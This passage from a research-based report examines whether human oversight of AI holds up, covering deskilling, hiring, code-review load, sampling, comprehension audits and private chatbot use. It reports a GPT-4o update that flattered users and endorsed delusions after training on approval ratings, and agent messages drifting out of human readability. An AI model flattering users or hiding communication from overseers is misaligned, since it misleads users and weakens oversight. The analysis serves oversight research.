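Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than at the start and three more often. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, although a smaller one is possible. However, the trial is a weak test of dependence for this group, because they may have relied on the AI too little to lose any skill. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it.

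The two studies also measured performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think any deskilling may therefore be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when the AI was on, so perhaps the Polish doctors had got used to searching less. This is plausible because three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Pedersen and colleagues also cite work by Okumura and colleagues, who saw no decline in unassisted detection over three years, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden one.

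A temporary decline would still matter for oversight, because endoscopists who routinely use AI, as those in Poland did, have to catch the growths it leaves unmarked. But both studies measured detection without AI, not how many of the AI's misses the doctors caught. The two are probably related.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial of learning as part of a research programme at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience.

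The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, with instructions and web search. Half also had a chatbot that could see their code and write a full, correct solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

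The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, against one in the AI group, and had to resolve them on their own. Some of these errors forced them to work out how Trio operates. The comparison between question types was exploratory and not preregistered, so the debugging result is less certain than the overall difference.

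Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the AI:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
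| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three groups scored about as well as those without AI, or better. People could therefore have the AI write code and still learn, as long as they then asked how the code worked. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own method, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The trial shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but it only suggests which habits protect learning.

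Goedecke, a programmer, questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?* whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers concluded. The trial doesn't prove this, because it covered only one hour, one quiz taken straight afterwards and one library, Trio, which no participant needed for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than a chatbot does, because agents leave the person less to do, but they didn't test this. Participants with AI had some sense that they had learned less. They rated their own learning lower than the others did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

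The pilots unintentionally showed how embedded AI already is. In the first, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure people complied.

Trials in other subjects suggest that the design of the AI tool matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication by doing the work themselves while an AI system evaluated and guided them. Their skill improved by about one standard deviation, a large effect.

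This may explain why AI doesn't seem to harm trainee endoscopists' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. The less experienced Norwegian doctors didn't get worse either. A box on the screen shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to steer the camera and examine the bowel, whereas the chatbot in the Trio trial could do the whole exercise.

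Public discussion of deskilling often starts from a different study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which MIT researchers used EEG to record electrical activity in the brains of people writing essays with and without a chatbot. Goedecke mentions it as an earlier paper that readers took as proof that AI makes people dumber. The study adds little evidence about oversight, partly because writing an essay is different work from finding the errors in someone else's. Lower brain activity during a task can also mean that the person is making less effort, and only a later test without the chatbot would show whether they have lost or failed to learn anything.

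### Fewer beginners to become experts

Even if AI didn't affect anyone's skills, there could be fewer skilled people later because employers hire fewer beginners now. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect and compared workers of different ages.

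Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

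Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive. If so, current overseers would keep their jobs and skills, but fewer people would enter the work that future overseers would come from. This closely resembles Bainbridge's worry about later generations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and not causal, for good reasons. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. Some of the relative decline began before ChatGPT, as a pandemic boom in exposed jobs faded. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

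Remote work is the main rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries. Occupations exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home. In separate estimates, a large difference in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

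Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners in particular, because they need more supervision and learn by watching senior colleagues, as The Irish Times (2026) explains, and both are harder at a distance. The timing also fits, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, was unconvinced and told Fortune (2026) that the paper measures remote work only indirectly and AI use even less well. He doesn't blame AI either, because employers tell him it is mainly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

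In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work only narrows the 18-point gap to 15 points, and young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to their own records and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They conclude that the two teams disagree because their data differ, which leaves the cause unresolved.

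If employers keep hiring fewer beginners, fewer people will learn the work well enough to oversee AI doing it, whether the cause is AI or remote work. But if remote work is responsible, the decline isn't evidence that routine AI use weakens oversight. Employment fell by 11%, so most of these young people are still working and learning, and a shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to appear.

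### Is the lost skill the one that finds the errors?

People who doubt that deskilling matters often point to calculators. Many people can no longer do long division by hand, but they learned to do it with a calculator and spent their time on harder problems. On this view, workers will lose some skills to AI and gain others, such as giving good instructions and testing results.

Calculators are a useful comparison because they show when losing a skill doesn't matter. A calculator rarely gets a sum wrong, so most wrong answers come from pressing the wrong key. Catching those mistakes takes only a rough sense of how big the answer should be. If someone enters 380 × 52 instead of 38 × 52, they get 19,760, and anyone who expects about 2,000 will notice the error without working out the product by hand.

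The same test gives mixed results for AI:

| Skill | Evidence that AI use weakens it | Needed to find the machine's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering programming syntax | Not tested in the Trio trial | Rarely, because the computer usually reports such errors itself |
| Debugging | Largest gap in the Trio trial | Yes |
| Reading code | Smallest gap in the Trio trial | Yes |
| Finding growths without AI | Fell in Poland, no clear fall in Norway | Yes, for growths the AI leaves unmarked |

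Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. That excluded the skill that best fits the calculator comparison, yet the AI group still scored worse on the skills the quiz did test. *Looks Fine to Me* also suggests that skill matters for checking, since advanced programmers resolved silent defects over three times as often as beginners.

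The optimists are right that keeping old skills isn't enough. If an AI system does a task better than its overseer, redoing the task by hand is a poor check, as Bainbridge noted. It is more useful to design a test that a correct answer must pass, which can be a new skill. But designing such tests requires knowing the subject. For example, a programmer will test whether a charge and an equal refund cancel out only if they realise that the account has to handle refunds. Someone who has delegated all such work from the start may not know what to test.

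The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that the comparison with calculators fails because calculators took a generation to dull mental arithmetic, while AI is changing expert work within months. It gives no data for either claim, and its main example is a hypothetical lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the feel for what is missing. Speed would matter if it left schools and employers too little time to decide which skills to keep teaching, but the studies so far are too short to show whether it does.

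Employers could preserve these skills by having people practise without AI, but they have to see a reason to pay for it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Managers of those systems also have the fewest failures to cite when they ask for training money.

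## Can human review keep pace with the work AI produces?

The third step of the argument is about volume. Reviewers have a limited number of hours, and more output leaves less time for each item:

review time per item = reviewer hours ÷ number of items

Suppose a team spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 code changes, or 30 minutes on each. If AI tools raise output to 2.09 times the old level, as happened at one software company, the team has about 42 changes to review and 14 minutes for each. To keep spending 30 minutes on each change it reviews, the team must either find another 11 hours a week or review only 20 changes and let the other 22 through unread.

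A team can also refuse to review some of the work it receives. *the final bottleneck*, an essay on software development, describes Pi, a project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people. An employer that bought AI tools to increase output is unlikely to do the same.

In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent longer on the hidden defects they resolved than on those they missed. Reviewers with less time therefore probably catch a smaller share of defects, although fourteen minutes may be enough for a simple change.

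### A company that doubled its output

The figure of 2.09 comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

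The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use reached by April 2026, increased output 1.46-fold. The true size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers face the whole increase in pull requests, whatever its cause.

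The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

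These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 of the original 100 to 99 of the 310, or 32%. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, so people were reviewing more than before but covering a smaller share.

Letting some pull requests through unread left reviewers more time for the rest. On these figures, the number each reviewer looked at rose about 1.6-fold rather than twofold. If reviewers spent the same total hours as before, which He and colleagues couldn't measure, 30 minutes per review would have fallen to 19.

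The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have time for only a limited number of thorough reviews. However, they may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, and better code would attract fewer comments.

Thorough reviews didn't get faster. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first draft to merging before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because fewer pull requests received such comments. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of pull requests understates how much there was to read.

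This company had many new projects, where the gains were largest, and unlimited budgets for AI tools. Most companies would probably see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

### What stable revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as a share of pull requests. A supporter of AI coding could conclude that the lost human review had little effect.

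The merge rate can't support this conclusion because it measures how much work gets through review, and review itself had become more lenient or automatic. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after merging, but developers revert only the changes they notice are faulty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them. That makes ten reverts and leaves ten faulty changes in the product. If 40 of the next 1,000 are faulty and developers notice and revert a quarter, there are again ten reverts, but 30 faulty changes remain.

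A sudden collapse in quality would still have shown up, because developers quickly notice code that breaks the product. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs.

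At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects or new ones that AI introduced, and the data don't show which. The study therefore provides decent evidence against an immediate drop in quality, but almost none about security holes, rare failures or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

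### More code than releases

Developers can write much more code without releasing much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is developed. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

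Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, more AI output would be useless without more human effort to match, so 0.25 means that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort.

The study doesn't separate review from testing, polishing and finding out what customers want, so review may not be what is holding releases back. A single release can also contain more code than it used to, so a 30% rise in releases doesn't prove that the remaining code is waiting. If review is the cause of the delay, oversight is working, since code waits until somebody has checked it. But managers then have a reason to speed up review. They can add people, and in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to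 final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to move resources to the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly automated the reviews instead.

Evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, is mixed. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests (proposed code changes) that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found much more review in the projects of prominent AI developers and larger organisations. People there reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors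 may explain it. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that used automation to submit hundreds a quarter.

Reviewers in these projects also left fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall to 35% of its earlier level. This is close to the 36% for pull requests with AI use, though the comparison is rough because the comment and output figures cover slightly different groups. The decline is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of attention to spread over more code.

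AI companies are the most extreme case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines. If each engineer spent as many hours on review as in 2024, each line would get an eighth of the attention.

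Anthropic says that if people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". That is one person's account, but it suggests that in some places people have stopped reviewing code, so review isn't a bottleneck there.

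### Several agents at once

Someone overseeing one AI agent can compare what the agent was asked to do with what it did. When several agents work together, the overseer also has to follow what they pass to one another. Three agents can form three pairs, ten can form 45, and 50 can form 1,225. If the agents communicate freely, the number of pairs to follow grows faster than the number of agents, but a designer can forbid most of these connections.

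Errors also become harder to trace. For example, three agents might handle a car insurance claim. The first reads a repair bill and records the amount in the wrong currency. The second checks that this amount is within the policy limit, and the third pays it. The second and third do their own tasks correctly, so a person who reviews only their work finds nothing wrong. Somebody has to go back to the bill to find the error.

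In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect. Oversight saturates when more needs attention than the overseers can handle, and the excess goes unchecked. They also warn that messages between agents may drift into forms that people can't read. When the agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation can control the whole system. The car insurer in the example could inspect its own three agents but perhaps not the garage's agent that produced the bill.

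The report is an analytical framework and doesn't measure how often oversight saturates. The trend toward people directly reviewing less of the work is fairly clear, though. Bodkin and colleagues recount that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a final stage of AI adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception". He put Anthropic one stage short of this in July 2026. Monitoring by exception means people look only at what something else has flagged, so they depend on the flags being right.

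### Work that a computer can't test

All the measurements so far come from software, which is unusually easy to check. Reid and colleagues point out that a computer can test code and that errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. A law firm that doubles its output with AI therefore can't rely on automatic tests as much as a software company can. If it cuts review time, it has fewer other checks to catch the errors its reviewers miss.

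AI doesn't increase the number of items people have to review in every field. A doctor who sees 20 patients writes about 20 notes, however quickly an AI system can draft them. Drafting with AI may even free some time for checking, and the risk is then that the doctor doesn't use that time to check, rather than that there are too many notes. Contracts and legal letters have no such limit, because a firm can send more of them, or longer ones, and the other side has to read them all. Insurance is in between, because AI doesn't cause more car accidents but does make claims and appeals easier to write.

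The argument that AI will produce more work than people can review is strongest where AI makes new work easy to create and computers can't test the results. It is weak where something outside the AI system, such as the number of patients, fixes the amount of work.

### Is it enough to check a sample?

The usual answer is that nobody needs to read everything. An overseer could check a sample of AI output, as factories test a sample of their products and auditors examine a sample of a company's transactions.

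Reviewing a random sample works well for common faults. Suppose an AI system performs 100,000 actions, 5% of them are faulty, and people carefully review a random 1%, which is 1,000 actions. They should find about 50 faults, which tells them that the system's fault rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is precise enough to decide whether to keep using the system, and it takes a hundredth of the work of reviewing every action.

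Now suppose that one of the 100,000 actions is a disaster, such as deleting a hospital's records. A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. If there are several severe faults, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of severe faults.

| Severe faults among 100,000 actions | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
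| 69 | 50% |
| 230 | 90% |

If people review a random 1% of actions, there have to be 69 severe faults before the sample has an even chance of including one. If there is only one severe fault, people would have to review 90% of all actions to have a 90% chance of including it. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they look at. If they catch 40%, about the same share as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, the chance of finding a single severe fault in the 1% sample falls from 1% to 0.4%.

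If people review a sample of 1,000 actions out of 100,000 and find no severe faults, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of severe faults is below about 0.3%. That would still allow for almost 300 severe faults in the full 100,000.

Overseers can do better by choosing what to review by risk instead of at random. Suppose that 1% of actions delete data or move money, and that 80% of severe faults occur among them. Reviewing all of those actions means checking no more actions than in a random 1% sample, but it raises the chance of seeing any given severe fault from 1% to 80%. This works well when overseers know in advance which actions are dangerous. It doesn't help with the other 20% of severe faults, and the insurance example shows how a costly error can begin in a step that looks like clerical work. Overseers can also review a small random sample of the remaining actions to find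 risks they missed, and AI monitors can read everything, if they are reliable enough.

Reviewing a random sample may be adequate for faults that people can easily undo later, such as a bad code change, since a fault that keeps recurring will eventually turn up. Review needs to catch irreversible faults, such as leaked passwords or a wrong dose of medicine, before they happen.

### Testing people's understanding

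Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would sample work to find people who don't understand what they have approved, a problem that may be common. The audits are for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems and increasingly use AI to do the research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible for it would then have to explain it in a meeting, at short notice and without help from AI.

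The auditors would ask how the work is designed, how the software behaves, why the team made its choices and what the results mean. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers in general don't know. Team members can divide the answers among themselves, but every important aspect needs at least one person who understands it. The auditors should also look for signs that this person understood it when the team approved the work, rather than learning it just before the audit.

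An audit can result in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a failed audit.

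A small number of random audits can detect widespread problems. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Audits may also change behaviour before they find anything, because a programmer who might have to explain the code later has a reason to read it first. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

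The main weakness is that a team can understand a piece of work without finding its faults. It can explain how its billing software should treat refunds and still have missed the line of code that ignores them. An audit would catch a team that has no idea how the software treats refunds, which is a different and perhaps more dangerous problem.

Comprehension audits test whether staff understand what they approve. Nobody has yet tried them at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for a year. The auditors would need to be as expert as the staff they question, and they would need long-term access to the company's code and plans. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise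 includes comprehension audits.

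## Who oversees the AI that people use in private life?

An employer can choose who reviews an AI system's work, limit how much each reviewer has to read, and test whether they understand what they approve. Nobody does this for AI used at home. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner wants the answer, acts on it, and is the only person who checks it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "role separation", which means that whoever benefits from an AI system's output should not also approve it, because that person has a reason not to intervene. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Most of these measures need an organisation to impose them, and a private user, who fills both roles, can't separate them.

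For much private use, the lack of outside oversight hardly matters. A person who cooks from a chatbot's recipe can judge it by eating the meal. Advice about health, money or relationships is harder to check, because the result may take months to appear and the user never learns what would have happened without the advice.

### What users can't see

If a chatbot tells someone that their sister is manipulative, they may take this as a perceptive judgment of her, because they can't see whether the chatbot says the same to most people who complain about a relative.

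Slow changes in a user's beliefs are also hard to notice. People judge a new claim by what they already believe, so if months of conversations have shifted those beliefs, a claim that once looked far-fetched may now look reasonable.

Some harms are visible only across many users. Suppose that 20% of people who ask a chatbot about a troubled relationship would end it without the chatbot's advice, and that the advice raises the share to 22%. Among a million such users, the advice would cause 20,000 extra break-ups. Each person who left because of the advice could give sensible reasons for leaving, but couldn't tell that they would otherwise have stayed.

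### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, so the company was studying its own product.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next. The study therefore mostly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes:

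- Reality distortion: Claude may leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or invents information.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by having Claude write every message to a romantic interest.

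One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the rates as follows:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

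These rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily with severe reality distortion potential. If these were spread evenly, someone who had two conversations a day would encounter one about every 21 months. In practice, the risk varies widely by topic and user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Rates were also higher among users who seemed to be in distress, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it.

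Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, and in about 1 in 5,600, a user acted against their own values. Some users in the second group had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to tell the chatbot.

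The scale arguably builds in a contestable idea of good advice. To be rated "none" for value judgements, Claude has to help users clarify their own values without imposing a judgement. A friend who says "he is treating you badly, and you should go" might be right but would fail that test. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. The study is therefore weak as a count of harm, but more useful as a rough count of conversations in which the user had stopped checking. Users with moderate or severe ratings typically asked for verdicts and instructions, and rarely pushed back.

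Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. For example, as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer users may have complained about plain failures, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that people check AI less as they get used to it.

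More troublingly, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, in all three categories. Approval fell below average where the transcript showed that a user had acted against their own values or judgement, often because the user regretted it. But it stayed above average where the user had adopted a false belief, since users can't report a belief as false while they still hold it.

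### When approval becomes a training signal

Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements about which responses they like. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. This works well as long as people prefer good answers to bad ones.

Careless approvals can start the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which training comes to favour answers that people check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but wants well-examined, correct work.

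Some invented numbers show when the loop would start. Suppose a chatbot can answer in a candid style, with doubts and caveats, or in a smooth style that leaves them out. Attentive users approve of 80% of candid answers and 60% of smooth ones. Inattentive users approve of 70% of candid answers and 90% of smooth ones. If *t* is the share of ratings that come from inattentive users, the approval rates are

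candid: 0.8 × (1 − t) + 0.7 × t

smooth: 0.6 × (1 − t) + 0.9 × t

Training favours the candid style while attentive users supply most of the ratings, and the smooth style once inattentive users do. The two styles are equal when the inattentive share, t, is one half. If smooth answers make more users inattentive, t keeps rising past that point. Even on these assumptions, the loop isn't inevitable, because it depends on who rates the answers and what else the developer rewards.

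Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and ranked them with a standard Anthropic preference model. Selecting more strongly for highly ranked responses did not much change the share that were disempowering. So this preference model did little to encourage or discourage such responses from Claude, whereas raw user ratings might have encouraged them.

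OpenAI had already given users' ratings more weight in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

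OpenAI's checks before release failed too. The new version did well in automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations that could hold up a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, so approval influenced the decision to release as well as the training.

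Within days, there were widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for outright delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI responded quickly, changing the model's instructions on the Sunday night, two days after completing the release, and starting to restore the old version on the Monday. It promised to test for flattery and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

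The episode confirms half of the loop, because ratings helped produce a model that flattered people. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to show whether flattery made users less careful and whether their carelessness then shaped the next model. Many users noticed the flattery, which shows that they aren't helpless, but it was crude and arrived all at once. A model that became slightly more agreeable with each update would have been harder to spot.

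### A month in a car that steers itself

People who expect private users to look after themselves point out that users have the strongest reason to be careful. Partly automated driving is a good test of this argument because a careless driver can die. The car steers, accelerates and brakes on its own, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, a role called being "on the loop" when the system is an AI agent.

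The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran two studies that each followed a group of drivers for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided.

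Two of the three groups of drivers in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* got worse with experience. These groups, of ten drivers each, were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. The nine drivers in the third group were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, and this changed little between fortnights. The comparison can't show why the groups differed, because they had different software versions and the researchers had recruited the third group from people who drove a lot on motorways. Still, some drivers became less attentive over time and others were often distracted from the start. The research on programmers suggests a similar pattern.

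In the other study, 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla. If its Autopilot system didn't detect hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then gave louder alerts, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over roughly 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, but initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile. Drivers had learned that nudging the wheel silenced the reminder, and did it faster as the weeks went by. They also looked away from the road more often than before in the seconds around each reminder, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. If Tesla had looked only at the fall in escalated alerts, it might have mistaken it for a sign that drivers were becoming more attentive.

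Driver monitoring changed what people did, since drivers responded to most reminders within about three seconds. But it didn't make them watch the road, because the sensor measured force on the steering wheel and drivers responded by applying that force. Both studies were small and used older cars (a 2017 Volvo and a 2020 Tesla), and a month is a short test period. Newer systems use cameras to follow the driver's eyes, which is closer to measuring attention.

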